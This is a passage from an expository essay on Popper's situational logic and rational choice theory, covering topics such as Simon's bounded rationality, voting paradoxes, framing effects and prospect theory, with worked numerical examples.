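In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) conclude from this that evidence about the brain cannot refute an economic theory, because the theory makes no claims about the brain. Suppose a scanner shows that the man's fear centres are active whenever he takes the certain 400 euros. The economist predicted which gamble he would pick next, so only his next pick can show whether she was right. In a passage that Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion (2015), Gul and Pesendorfer accept the common practice of using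 psychological insights to inspire models and of taking account of experiments that challenge a model's assumptions about behaviour. But they object to using the workings of the brain as direct evidence about economic theories.

In Econlib's *A Verdict on Mindless Economics* (2006), Bryan Caplan accepted part of Gul and Pesendorfer's argument, agreeing that nobody would need to read a new study of cats to reject a claim that it disproved a theorem about prime numbers. But he complained that they come close to separating economics from psychology by definition. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues, in a more technical reply, that standard economics has content that no general procedure for observing choices can reveal, so economists already rely on other evidence.

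Choices can reveal too little about why a person acted. Suppose a man pays 50 euros for a policy that will pay him 100 euros if his street floods. He may think a flood is as likely as not, or he may think it much less likely but expect to need money badly if it happens. The formula multiplies the probability of a flood by the utility of having money after one, so an economist who lowers the probability and raises the utility to match will predict the same purchases. This does not matter if she only wants to predict purchases. But Popper's investigator has to state the man's aims and his information separately, so he needs other evidence, such as the flood map that the council sent to every house. The map is neither a choice nor a brain scan. The letter to Charlemagne would have been the same kind of evidence, and a historian who accepted only choices would have to ignore it.

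### The best act and an appropriate one

Popper's early wording was close to the economists'. Gorton points out that in *The Poverty of Historicism* he described rational people as making "optimal" use of the information they have. But in a 1963 lecture to economists at Harvard, where he might have been expected to stress their influence on him, he required only that people act "adequately". Gorton concludes that situational logic became less like economics as Popper developed it, although he admits the texts are not entirely clear.

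An agent can maximise utility only if her preferences are consistent enough to be ranked on a single scale. Notturno notes that Popper's agents can have aims that are vague or contradict one another. The contradiction is part of the situation and makes the aims harder to achieve, much as a locked door would. Notturno adds that investigators who make maximising utility part of the rationality principle stop asking whether people have that aim, and overlook the other aims it competes with.

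Gorton gives the example of an earthquake that breaks a town's water mains. Bottled water becomes scarce, and shopkeepers could charge several times the usual price. Most keep the usual price and limit how many bottles each customer can buy. An investigator who uses situational logic can treat a norm against profiting from a disaster as part of the situation, so the shopkeepers act appropriately by following it. An economist who assumes that shopkeepers want only profit has to find a hidden gain, for instance that customers will remember who treated them fairly.

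These explanations have different consequences, so they could be tested against each other. A shopkeeper who had sold up and was leaving town the following week would have no reputation to protect. We would expect him to raise his price if the economist is right, but not if he is following the norm.

Gorton, following the political scientists Donald Green and Ian Shapiro, calls a theory of rationality "thin" if it requires only that people have consistent preferences and act to satisfy them as fully as possible. A "thick" theory also specifies what people want, usually something selfish such as wealth. Rational choice theory does not have to assume that people are selfish or greedy. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends may be choosing the best way to achieve his aim. Economists assume selfishness because it lets them make predictions that a test could easily prove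 wrong.

The best-known example comes from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a union wins higher wages for a whole factory, a worker gets the increase whether or not she paid her dues, and her dues alone make almost no difference to whether the union wins. A selfish worker will therefore not join unless members receive something that others do not, such as insurance. Most political scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it. But if workers may also care about one another, or about doing their share, Olson's prediction no longer follows. An investigator then has to find out what the workers in each factory want, as Popper would have required from the start.

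### One exit or several

In *Situational Determinism in Economics* (1972), Spiro Latsis, a student of Popper's colleague Imre Lakatos, asked when a description of the situation leaves the agent only one thing to do. He called such situations "single exit". He used the term *situational determinism* for the economists' programme of explaining what firms do as if they were always in single-exit situations.

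The standard example is a firm too small to affect the price of what it sells. Suppose a farmer can sell any amount of wheat at 20 euros a tonne, and that growing q tonnes costs q² euros. His profit is

20q − q².

His profit is 99 euros at 9 tonnes, 100 at 10 and 99 at 11. The slope of the profit curve, 20 − 2q, is zero at q = 10, so 10 tonnes is the most profitable output.

A farmer who grew 9 tonnes would earn only a euro less, so the situation does not yet force him to grow 10. If he must also pay 100 euros in rent, he breaks even at 10 tonnes and makes a loss at any other output. Competition tends to produce this situation, because newcomers keep entering a profitable trade until the price has fallen far enough to remove the profit. A farmer who loves money and a farmer who only wants to keep the land his parents worked must then both grow 10 tonnes or eventually give up, so an economist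 who knows the price and the costs does not need to know which motive a farmer has.

With only a few firms the economist needs to know more. Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed the case of two owners of mineral springs in 1838. Suppose that bottling costs nothing, and that if the owners sell q1 and q2 crates a day, the price of a crate is 60 − q1 − q2 euros. The first owner earns q1 × (60 − q1 − q2), which is highest when

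q1 = (60 − q2) / 2.

Her best output depends on what she expects the other owner to do. If she expects him to sell 10 crates, she should sell 25, and if she expects 20, she should sell 20. When both sell 20, each earns 400 euros and neither can earn more by changing output alone. If both sold only 15, the price would rise to 30 euros and each would earn 450. Each would then be tempted to sell a few more, and whether they resist depends on how each thinks the other will react tomorrow, which the demand for water and the cost of bottling it do not determine.

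Some situations leave several acts open even when nobody is tempted to cheat. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), recalled that local telephone calls in Oberlin, Ohio, used to be cut off after three minutes. Suppose both people want to go on talking. They fail if both ring back, because the line is engaged, or if both wait. An *equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which nobody would do better by changing only their own. Leaving aside choices made at random, there are two equilibria here. Either the original caller rings back while the other person waits, or the reverse. The two people have the same aim and the same information, and both equilibria serve them equally well, so the instruction to maximise doesn't settle who should ring back.

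The people of Oberlin came to expect the original caller to ring back. If an investigator adds this custom to the situation, each person has only one reasonable course of action. Popper's emphasis on institutions is useful here, because an investigator who follows it will look for such customs. But the opposite custom would have worked just as well, so the logic of the original situation cannot explain why Oberlin had this one. Gorton reports that the sociologist Peter Hedström and colleagues criticised Popper for neglecting situations with more than one equilibrium.

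A person with no rivals or partners can also have several exits. Frederick describes someone choosing between two equally good plumbers who quote the same price. He also describes an investor choosing among three funds that pay the same return: one protects the environment, another helps poor people, and the third pays for medical research. The investor may be unable to say how much clean water is worth a given amount of relief from illness. In other cases, such as choosing whom to marry, people do not know enough to say which option is suitable.

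Latsis thought that economists who study such cases have to look at how decision-makers actually decide. Frederick replies that situational logic still gives a partial explanation. The investigator can show why the customer rang one of those two plumbers and not one of the twenty others in the directory, and can predict that the next customer will ring one of the two. This is a fair defence, but accepting it means giving up Popper's ambition of turning everything psychological into part of the situation, because it leaves out whatever made the customer choose one plumber over the other.

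Debra Satz and John Ferejohn, in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), argued that rational choice explanations are most convincing where constraints on action are severe. Economists explain firms in competitive markets better than they explain shoppers, and political scientists explain parties better than they explain voters. A firm that ignores profit goes bankrupt and a party that ignores votes loses office, but a shopper who chooses badly faces no comparable penalty. In Satz and Ferejohn's view, the structure of the market explains what firms do, rather than the psychology of their owners.

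The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that a limited budget alone can make demand fall when the price rises, as textbooks predict, even if shoppers choose at random and have no aim. Suppose shoppers have 20 euros each and divide the money randomly between apples and other things. When apples cost 1 euro, a shopper can buy anything from 0 to 20, and the average is 10. When apples cost 2 euros, a shopper can buy at most 10, and the average falls to 5.

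Satz and Ferejohn's argument supports Popper where the situation tightly constrains people's choices, and it is consistent with his advice to focus theoretical work on the situation. But it explains less about individuals than it seems to. If badly run farms go bankrupt, that explains why the surviving farms grow about 10 tonnes each, but not why a particular farmer chose 10. The argument also gives little support for using the method outside markets, as Popper did, because voters, generals and scientists can often do the wrong thing for years without being forced out as badly run farms are.

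### Why people vote

A voter is under almost no constraint, and her case has embarrassed rational choice theorists since Anthony Downs raised it in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Suppose that a victory for her candidate would be worth 10,000 dollars to her, and that her chance of casting the deciding vote is one in ten million. The expected benefit of voting is

10,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.001 dollars,

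or a tenth of a cent. If the trip to the polling station costs her half an hour that she values at 10 dollars, the cost is ten thousand times the benefit. She will also enjoy her candidate's policies, and the survival of democracy, whether she votes or not.

If everyone stayed at home for this reason, a single vote would decide the election and be worth casting, so the theory implies a tiny turnout rather than none. Actual turnout is much higher. Gorton cites figures regularly above 75 per cent in many Western European countries, and about half of those eligible usually vote in American national elections. The theory does better with changes in turnout. Studies have found that bad weather lowers turnout and election-day registration raises it, as one would expect if inconvenience deters voters.

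William Riker and Peter Ordeshook proposed a repair in 1968. They added a term D for the satisfaction of doing one's duty, so that a person votes when

p × B + D > C,

where p is the chance of deciding the election, B the benefit of winning and C the cost of voting. With p × B at a tenth of a cent, D has to do all the work. Gorton objects that an economist who may add a good feeling whenever she needs one can make any action rational, including a vow of chastity.

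Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina had offered another repair in 1974, twenty years before Ferejohn's paper with Satz. They proposed that people ignore probabilities and try to avoid the greatest possible regret. In the example above, a woman who votes without affecting the result regrets 10 dollars. A woman who stays at home and sees her candidate lose by one vote regrets 9,990 dollars, so by this rule she should vote. Gorton doubts that many voters think like this. He adds that the woman who stayed at home would have no more reason to blame herself than any of the millions of other supporters who did the same. Someone who followed the rule would also never cross a road to reach the polling station, because they would ignore how unlikely they were to be run over.

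A better repair is to change the voter's aim. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) that people may vote for the good of others. Suppose the right result is worth 10,000 dollars to each of 200 million citizens, and the voter cares about a stranger's dollar a thousandth as much as about her own. The result is then worth 2 billion dollars to her, and a one in ten million chance of securing it is worth 200 dollars, well above the cost of the trip to the polls. A larger electorate makes her less likely to decide the election but increases the number of people who benefit, so large elections need not have low turnout. This explanation requires only the thin theory and an ordinary amount of concern for other people, though Gorton calls the attempt to explain turnout by rational choice theory alone "a rather silly enterprise".

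Gorton's own explanation adds a norm to the situation. The typical voter knows that her vote will probably not matter and that she will benefit whether or not she votes. She votes because people in her country think that citizens ought to, and following this norm takes very little effort. Gorton admits that this explanation is close to a "pedantic restatement of the obvious". He thinks the interesting work is finding out how people acquire such norms, and he expects political psychologists to do much of it.

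He also claims that the norm is not ad hoc, although he thinks Riker and Ordeshook's D is. He seems to judge his own explanation too leniently. If the only evidence for the norm is that people vote, it explains their voting no better than D does. Both explanations need a test that does not depend on already knowing the turnout.

Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer carried out such a test before a primary election in Michigan in 2006. They posted different letters to tens of thousands of households. Among people who received no letter, 29.7 per cent voted. A letter that reminded people of their civic duty raised turnout to 31.5 per cent. A letter that listed the recipients' and their neighbours' voting records, and promised an updated list after the election, raised it to 37.8 per cent. The researchers raised turnout by changing what the neighbours would find out, which is a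 fact about the voters' situation, and did not have to measure anyone's sense of duty. Gorton can count this as evidence for his norm, but a rational choice theorist can also count the neighbours' disapproval as a disadvantage of staying at home. The experiment is evidence against any account that includes only the result of the election and the trouble of getting to the polls.

### Predicting what people will do

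Economists value their theory largely for its predictions. Notturno quotes a textbook in which Edwin Mansfield says that the purpose of a model is to make predictions about the real world. He contrasts this with situational logic, which he thinks explains only past acts. One of his reasons is that people react to predictions about themselves. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the king in Greek legend whose father brought about a prophecy by trying to prevent it. If the radio announces that petrol stations will be empty by midnight, drivers will rush to fill their tanks, and that rush alone may empty the stations.

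*The Poverty of Historicism* also counts against so strict a limit. In a passage that Notturno himself quotes, Popper wrote that all theoretical sciences offer causal explanations and test them "by way of predictions". Such a prediction can be about the past, as when a historian works out what an archive should contain before she opens it, but Popper did not restrict predictions to the past. In the book's preface he argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict scientifically what people will come to know. He added that some social predictions are still possible. Economists, for example, can test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. He was attacking prophecies such as the inevitable victory of the working class, not the forecast that a frost will put builders out of work.

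Frederick raises a problem for even this modest kind of forecast. Besides acting suitably to their aims, which he calls instrumental rationality, people can question their own view of the situation, which he calls critical rationality. The working paper *Some Reflections on Popper's Approach to Rationality* (2015) similarly finds two notions of rationality in Popper, one from his theory of how people learn and one from situational analysis. Frederick argues that the two kinds conflict. Suppose an agent can see only one suitable action. She knows she may be wrong about the facts, about what she values or about what follows from them, so she may look for a better idea or test her view by doing what it implies cannot work. Kepler's optics led him to think that nobody could build a telescope, but Galileo built one by trial and error. Since it can be reasonable to act against the best available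 view, the rationality principle no longer implies that she will take the only action that seems suitable to her.

Frederick proposes replacing the principle with probabilities. Doubt takes effort, and people never question most of what they believe. Someone who sees a single exit and does not question it will take it with a probability close to 1, and it is below 1 only because people sometimes act irrationally. Someone aware that she might be wrong will probably still take it, but perhaps a little less often. Frederick admits that this last claim is a low-level psychological hypothesis. He thinks Popper might not have minded such a small concession, but it is still a concession, because the description of the situation does not imply the claim.

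The probabilities explain why crowds are easier to predict than individuals. Suppose each of 1,000 drivers who hear about a strike has a 95 per cent chance of going to fill up. If they decide independently, the number who go will almost certainly be between 925 and 975. But one driver who faces ten such decisions in a row has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 10) of doing the expected thing every time. A historian who follows one person through a long crisis should therefore expect to be surprised, even if her account of every situation is correct.

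Frederick's solution works less well for new ideas, because people copy them and so do not decide independently. The wheat farmer grows 10 tonnes as long as q tonnes cost him q² euros. If he finds a method that halves that cost, his best output at the same price is 20 tonnes, and his neighbours will soon adopt the method too. An economist who hears of it can predict that the farmers will grow more wheat and that the price will fall, but she could not have predicted the method without inventing it.

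## The case that psychology cannot be left out

Latsis contrasted situational determinism with a rival programme, *economic behavioralism*, whose followers study how people reach decisions and therefore need a psychological theory of choice. Its leading figure was Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American who worked in economics, psychology and computer science. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon (1976) replied to Latsis that followers of both programmes assume people are rational but mean different things by "rational". If he was right, an investigator can describe a situation completely, as Popper asked, and still be unable to derive what the agent did.

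### When nobody can find the best act

In a second chapter with the same title, Simon called behaviour *substantively rational* when it is appropriate for reaching given goals under given conditions. This is close to Popper's rationality principle. Simon's example is the cheapest diet that contains enough protein, vitamins and minerals. Anyone who knows the price and contents of every food can calculate it without knowing anything about the eater except her goal. Simon wrote that economists had no reason to read any psychology as long as they assumed that people act on such answers.

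Simon called behaviour *procedurally rational* when it results from appropriate deliberation, which is what psychologists usually mean by "rational". To judge whether behaviour is rational in this sense, one has to know how the person reached the decision. He also used the better-known term *bounded rationality* for the rationality of people whose knowledge and powers of calculation are limited. Barros argues in *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality* that bounded rationality served Simon mainly as a criticism of economists, and that procedural rationality better sums up his own view.

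The distinction affects what an investigator predicts only when the agent cannot work out the best act, because what she does then depends on how she searches for a good one and when she stops.

A pilot has to fly supplies to a village that a flood has cut off. Her plane can carry 100 kilograms, and she wants to supply as many people as possible. She can choose from four crates:

| Crate | Weight (kg) | People supplied for a week |
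|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 55 |
| D | 30 | 39 |

One sensible rule is to load the crate that supplies the most people, then the one that supplies the next most and still fits. If the pilot follows this rule, she takes A and D, which supply 109 people. Another sensible rule is to start with the crate that supplies the most people per kilogram. If she follows that one, she takes D and B, which supply 99. Neither rule gives the best load, B and C, which weighs exactly 100 kilograms and supplies 115.

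Her load also depends on when she stops searching. If she uses the second rule and accepts the first load that supplies at least 95 people, she leaves with D and B. If she holds out for 100, she keeps looking. Replacing D with A makes the plane too heavy, but replacing D with C gives her the load for 115 people, and she stops there. Simon called such a threshold an aspiration level, and choosing the first option that reaches it *satisficing*. The pilot's aim, the plane and the labels on the crates are the same throughout, yet she flies with three different loads.

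The pilot could have checked all 16 combinations of four crates, but forty crates allow about a trillion, and she has an hour. If an investigator takes Koertge's second step, "the appropriate thing to do is X", and makes X the best load, he will usually derive a load she did not take. He can instead count any reasonable load as appropriate, but then he cannot derive which one she took.

Simon thought most real problems are like this. His favourite case was chess, where nobody knows the best move in every position, even now that computer programs beat every human player. Psychologists who studied expert players, beginning with Adriaan de Groot in Amsterdam, found that the players rarely consider 100 possible sequences of moves before choosing one. They recognise familiar patterns of pieces, look ahead along a few promising lines and stop when a move seems good enough. Popper's method takes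 account of the information people have, but Simon concluded that we cannot predict what they will do in complicated situations without also knowing how they represent the problem and which methods of calculation they can use.

Simon drew further evidence from businesses. R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch reported in 1939 that firms often set prices by adding a fixed percentage to their average direct costs, instead of calculating the most profitable price. After the Second World War, American corporations invited economists to spend a month or more in their offices. The economists found that managers needed a way to estimate, for example, how much an extra dollar of advertising would bring in, rather than advice to maximise profit.

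The procedure can also determine the outcome for a whole market. Simon called markets with only a few producers the "permanent and ineradicable scandal of economic theory", because what is best for each producer depends on what the others choose. Cournot's answer assumed a procedure in which each producer treats the others' output as fixed. The two owners of mineral springs then sell 20 crates a day each. But suppose that the first owner works out how the second will react. If she sells q1 crates, he will sell (60 − q1) / 2, so she earns

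q1 × (60 − q1 − (60 − q1) / 2) = q1 × (30 − q1 / 2).

This is highest when q1 = 30, and he then sells 15. Demand and costs have not changed, but total output has risen from 40 crates to 45 and the price has fallen from 20 euros to 15.

In his Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Edward Mason, Fritz Machlup and Milton Friedman had placed the study of how people really make decisions outside economics. That division of labour is reasonable when the way people decide makes no difference to the outcome, as in a crowded wheat market, but not when it does, as with the mineral springs.

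### One choice in two wordings

Simon's arguments leave open the possibility that people act appropriately whenever the problem is easy enough. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested people on problems with very easy arithmetic. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, they accepted the economists' theory as an ideal but denied that it describes how real people behave. They agreed with the economist Joseph Schumpeter that it was more a "logic of choice" than a "psychology of value".

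Their best-known evidence is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and then choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose A, the certain option.

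A second group of 155 read about programmes C and D. Under C, 400 people would die. Under D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. C is the same as A, since saving 200 out of 600 means losing 400, and D is the same as B. But only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain programme, and 78 per cent chose the gamble.

Each student answered only one version, so the experiment did not show any individual choosing differently. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students (72 minus 22 per cent) would have chosen differently had they read the other version. Expected utility theory can explain either majority alone, because someone may reasonably prefer a certain result to a gamble, or the reverse. But since the theory assigns utilities to outcomes, and the outcomes were the same in both versions, it cannot explain the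 two majorities together.

The largest recent replication, *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021), used a survey of people living through a real epidemic. It analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries, who had found the survey through social media between March and May 2020. The researchers asked people to imagine the disease in their own country and assigned the two wordings at random. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* describes the same survey before Rachev and colleagues removed incomplete answers. In that dataset, 66.2 per cent of those who read about lives saved chose the certain programme, while 63.5 per cent of those who read about deaths chose the gamble.

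The majorities reversed again, though the share choosing the certain programme fell by 30 percentage points instead of 50. Other studies also find a smaller effect than the original. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports a difference of 22 points in a pooled analysis of more than 40 earlier studies, and about 26 points in a 2022 project that varied the numbers, the subject and the layout. The respondents in the pandemic survey were mostly women and not a representative sample of any country. But so many different samples show an effect in the same direction that the reversal is very unlikely to have been an accident of the two original classrooms.

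### Why prospect theory predicts the reversal

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with *prospect theory*, which they had published in 1979. In this theory, unlike expected utility theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as their current situation, and they weigh probabilities unevenly, giving too little weight to moderate and high ones.

The value function, v, translates gains and losses into how much they matter to the person. It is steep near the reference point and flattens out in both directions, so its graph looks like a stretched S. The difference between gaining 10 dollars and gaining 20 feels larger than the difference between gaining 110 and gaining 120, and the same goes for losses. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the function from people's choices about money as

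v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

These numbers were not meant for human lives, but they illustrate how the reversal comes about. The first wording suggests a reference point at which all 600 people die, so every survivor is a gain. Leaving aside the uneven weighting of probabilities, the certain programme has a value of

v(200) = 106,

and the gamble has a value of

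1/3 × v(600) = 93.

The certain programme wins because the second and third hundred pairs of survivors add less value than the first. The second wording suggests a reference point at which nobody has died yet, so every death is a loss. The certain programme now has a value of

v(−400) = −439,

and the gamble has a value of

2/3 × v(−600) = −418.

The gamble is now the less bad option because the last 200 deaths add less to the loss than the earlier ones. The factor of 2.25 represents *loss aversion*, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. It does not affect this comparison because it multiplies both losses.

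A defender of situational logic can reply that the two groups had different information. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and a reader may take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. Kühberger reports that the effect disappeared when the political scientist James Druckman described the certain programme as saving 200 people and letting 400 die. The fuller wording leaves nothing to guess, which fits the reply, but it also suggests both reference points at once, so prospect theory can explain the result too. The situational explanation therefore remains plausible for the disease problem.

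It does much worse with another problem in the 1981 paper. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together:

- a certain gain of 240 dollars, or a 25 per cent chance of gaining 1,000;
- a certain loss of 750 dollars, or a 75 per cent chance of losing 1,000.

In the first decision, 84 per cent took the certain gain, and in the second 87 per cent took the gamble. Seventy-three per cent made both choices, which together give a 25 per cent chance of winning 240 dollars and a 75 per cent chance of losing 760. Only 3 per cent made the two opposite choices, which together give a 25 per cent chance of winning 250 dollars and a 75 per cent chance of losing 750. The second combination is 10 dollars better whether one wins or loses. When the researchers showed another 86 people the two combinations already added up, all 86 chose the better one.

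No attitude to risk makes it sensible to take the worse combination. The wording gave the people in the first group all the information they needed to find the better one, but they did not combine the two decisions. To explain their choices, an investigator has to know that people tend to consider such decisions one at a time, which is a fact about how people think. Miller likewise uses prospect theory to illustrate the problem that apparently irrational behaviour poses for the rationality principle.

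### Testing a psychological hypothesis

Popper claimed in thesis 26 that psychological hypotheses are hardly ever open to criticism by rational argument. This is wrong as a claim about psychology in general. He made it in 1961, before prospect theory existed, and he had long regarded psychoanalysis as a theory that its followers could reconcile with any behaviour. Prospect theory predicts that the majority preference will reverse in the disease problem, while expected utility theory predicts that it will not. If the second group had also preferred the certain programme, Tversky and Kahneman would have had to explain why.

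Some predictions have failed. The 1992 version of prospect theory implies that the usual pattern reverses when probabilities are low, so that people gamble for gains, as they do when they buy lottery tickets, and play safe with losses, as they do when they buy insurance. Kühberger and colleagues looked for this reversal in the framing experiments they pooled in 1999 and did not find it.

Rachev and colleagues also exposed psychological hypotheses to refutation, as Popper asked scientists to do. Before analysing the answers, they wrote down six predictions about how people's feelings would affect their choices. They expected people under stress, and people worried about the virus, to choose the certain programme more often and to be more easily swayed by the wording. They expected people with little trust in their government's handling of the epidemic to gamble more and to be less easily swayed.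 Stress and worry did go with a slightly larger effect of wording, but the other four predictions failed.

His complaint still applies to part of the evidence. Kühberger points out that prospect theory includes no account of how many people should depart from its predictions, as about a quarter did in the disease problem. Researchers usually count a result in favour of the theory if significantly more than half of people choose as it predicts. If they took it to predict everyone's choice, the same result would refute it. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that an S-shaped value function does not describe everyone well, so no single person's choice can contradict their theory.

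Research on how people revise their beliefs has a similar gap. Simon describes experiments in which people ignored what they already knew and relied entirely on new evidence, however unreliable, and others in which people changed their minds far less than the new evidence warranted. Both findings may well be correct. But a psychologist who can cite either one after the event explains very little until someone works out which circumstances lead people to overreact and which to underreact.

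### Emotion and changing wants in revolutions

The economist Allen Oakley objected more broadly in *Popper's ontology of situated human action* (2002) that Popper's demand for objectivism and formalism had "lost contact with the psychological and subjectivist realities" of human life. As a result, he argued, situational analysis does not convincingly explain the decisions behind social events. Oakley still wanted to keep the method. He thought Popper had worked out important parts of a theory of what the social world consists of, and that filling the theory's gaps would bring the method closer to how people really act.

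The objection is weaker when the aim is only to explain a broad pattern. Nobody needs to know how building firms reach their decisions to see why they dismiss workers when the ground freezes. The objection is stronger when people's feelings and wants change during the events being explained. Gorton gives the example of revolution, drawing on the work of the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster.

A citizen who wants the king overthrown faces a choice like that of Olson's factory worker. If the revolution succeeds, she benefits whether or not she joined it, and if she joins she may be shot. She therefore has good reason to stay at home, and in most years nearly everyone does. Elster thinks that emotions help to explain why people sometimes march anyway. Someone who has just seen soldiers fire on her neighbours may be too angry to give the danger its usual weight. In *A Plea for Mechanisms*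 (1998) he notes that harsher oppression makes people both fear and hate a tyrant more. Oppression deters a rebellion if the fear is stronger and helps to provoke one if the hatred is. An investigator who converts the hatred into "the aim of overthrowing the tyrant" leaves out its strength, on which the outcome depends.

Elster also studied how people's desires form. *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, describes *adaptive preferences*, in which people who see no way of getting something often stop wanting it. Alexis de Tocqueville had observed in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856) that support for the French Revolution was strongest around Paris, where the old order had already loosened, and resistance was fiercest near the mouth of the Loire, where that order was most intact. He thought that people patiently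 endure a hardship that seems inevitable but find it unbearable once they can imagine escaping it, which would mean that reform can create demand for more reform.

Popper's method allows an investigator to trace an aim back to an earlier situation, but this does not help much with adaptive preferences. The method explains a change by showing that it was appropriate, as when a firm adopts a cheaper technique. The fox who cannot reach the grapes comes to dislike them without noticing the change, rather than deciding to dislike them because this would suit his situation. The change would probably not work if he did notice it.

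But Tocqueville's pattern can also be explained without assuming that people's wants changed. People who have resented their lords all along learn from a government concession that protest can succeed and may be less dangerous than they thought. Letters and diaries could help historians choose between the two explanations. If people had resented their lords all along, some of them should have complained in private before the reforms, whereas if their wants had adapted, private complaints should have become common only afterwards.

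Elster's psychology is much harder to test than prospect theory. He admits that such mechanisms often let us explain an event but not predict it, because we do not know in advance whether fear or hatred will prevail. A historian who attributes a revolt to hatred because it broke out, and would have attributed peace to fear, is giving exactly the kind of explanation Popper objected to. She needs separate evidence that people hated the tyrant more than they feared him, such as what they wrote, sang or risked before the revolt began.

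### Can averages hide the psychology?

Social scientists mostly want to explain what happens to prices, wages or votes, which depend on many people. If one shopper spends too much and another too little, the mistakes may cancel. Suppose each person's mistake consists of a part b that everyone shares and a part e that differs from person to person and is zero on average. The average mistake of n people is then

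b + (e1 + e2 + ... + en) / n.

If the individual mistakes are independent, the second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but b stays the same. In the pandemic survey, tens of thousands of people answered each version, which made the difference between the versions easier to see. If a country held a referendum on the two programmes, the wording of the ballot paper might decide the result, however many people voted.

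The economist John Muth relied on a similar idea in 1961, when he proposed that firms' expectations scatter around the prediction of economic theory. Simon replied that even if this were true, it would tell us little about how rational the firms are, since people whose forecasts are right on average can still behave foolishly in all sorts of ways. A baker's sales forecasts may be right on average and still be off by 50 loaves every day, and how much bread he throws away depends on the daily errors. A situational model can therefore leave out individual quirks only where the average is what matters, and averaging does not remove mistakes that most people share.

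### Learning and selection

Experience might remove the shared mistakes. In a classic experiment that Simon describes, people predict the next symbol in a random sequence in which 70 per cent of the symbols are of one kind. Someone who always predicts the commoner symbol is right 70 per cent of the time. Most people look for a pattern instead and predict each symbol about as often as it appears. They are then right only

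0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58,

or 58 per cent of the time. The only exceptions Simon knew of were some well-known game theorists. But David Shanks and colleagues reported in 2002 that when they offered substantial payments, regular feedback and long practice, a large proportion of people did learn to keep predicting the commoner symbol.

The evidence on framing supports this reply less well. Rachev and colleagues did find a smaller effect among the 6,946 people who said they recognised the disease problem than among the 69,370 who did not. But people can recognise a famous puzzle without having learned to avoid the same mistake elsewhere. Tversky and Kahneman found the reversal among university teachers and physicians as well as students. People who played a version of the two-decision problem for real money also tended to choose the worse combination.

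Competition can drive out people who do not learn from their mistakes. A trader who kept swapping the better combination for the worse one would lose 10 dollars each time to whoever took the other side of the deal, and would soon run out of capital. But nobody trades against a health minister who chooses a programme because of how her advisers worded it, and she may never face the same decision again. A firm also needs only to do as well as its rivals to survive, so if every relief airline loaded its planes by the per-kilogram rule, competition would not reveal that a better load existed. Learning and selection therefore support situational explanations where people face similar problems repeatedly, find out quickly how they did and bear the consequences of their mistakes. Many political decisions, and nearly all revolutions, lack at least one of these conditions.

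### Limits of calculation as part of the situation

Another reply adds the limits of calculation to the description of the situation. The pilot had an hour, a pencil and 40 crates. Economists can turn this into an ordinary maximising problem by weighing the time she spends calculating against the likely gain. She should then keep looking for a better load until another minute is worth more than the improvement it is likely to bring.

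Simon granted that the matter can be described this way, but he thought the reply changed the subject from finding the best act to finding a workable procedure, which was what he wanted economists to study. The reply also leads to a regress. To work out when to stop, the pilot needs to know how much better the unexamined loads are likely to be, and working that out may be harder than the calculation it is supposed to cut short. At some point she has to stop without first calculating whether she should.

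Popper never required agents to maximise, so he could answer more simply. If the relief agency's manual has a rule that pilots first load the crates that supply the most people per kilogram, the manual is an institution and belongs in the situation. An investigator can then derive that the pilot takes crates D and B. Simon's account of expertise supports this answer, because he stressed that people learn their procedures from others. Bobby Fischer played chess differently in 1972 from Paul Morphy in 1861, and Simon attributed much of the difference to what chess players had collectively learned in between. An investigator can find that knowledge in books without examining either man's mind.

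This works well for procedures that people share and can write down, but less well for what a person notices. In 1973 William Chase and Simon briefly showed chess players positions from real games and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. A master placed far more pieces correctly than a beginner did. When the pieces stood at random, the master lost almost all of this advantage, so his memory was not better in general. He had learned to recognise thousands of patterns that no manual lists. An investigator could describe this ability as part of the master's situation, but that risks making the explanation trivial, as does describing a bias as a piece of information. Chase and Simon also needed a psychological experiment to discover the ability, so anyone who uses it to explain a move is relying on psychology.

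## Whether the situation is the real one or the one the agent sees

A chess master and a beginner look at the same board, but only the master sees that the king is in danger. To explain the beginner's next move, an investigator has to decide whether that danger belongs in the description of the situation. Popper did not settle this in his early accounts of his method. *Popper's 'Rationality Principle' reconsidered* (Palacio-Vera and Ayala, 2016) quotes a late note to his Harvard lecture, in which he distinguished the situation as it actually was, the situation as the agent saw it, and the situation as the agent could have, and perhaps ought to have, seen it.

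### An order at sea

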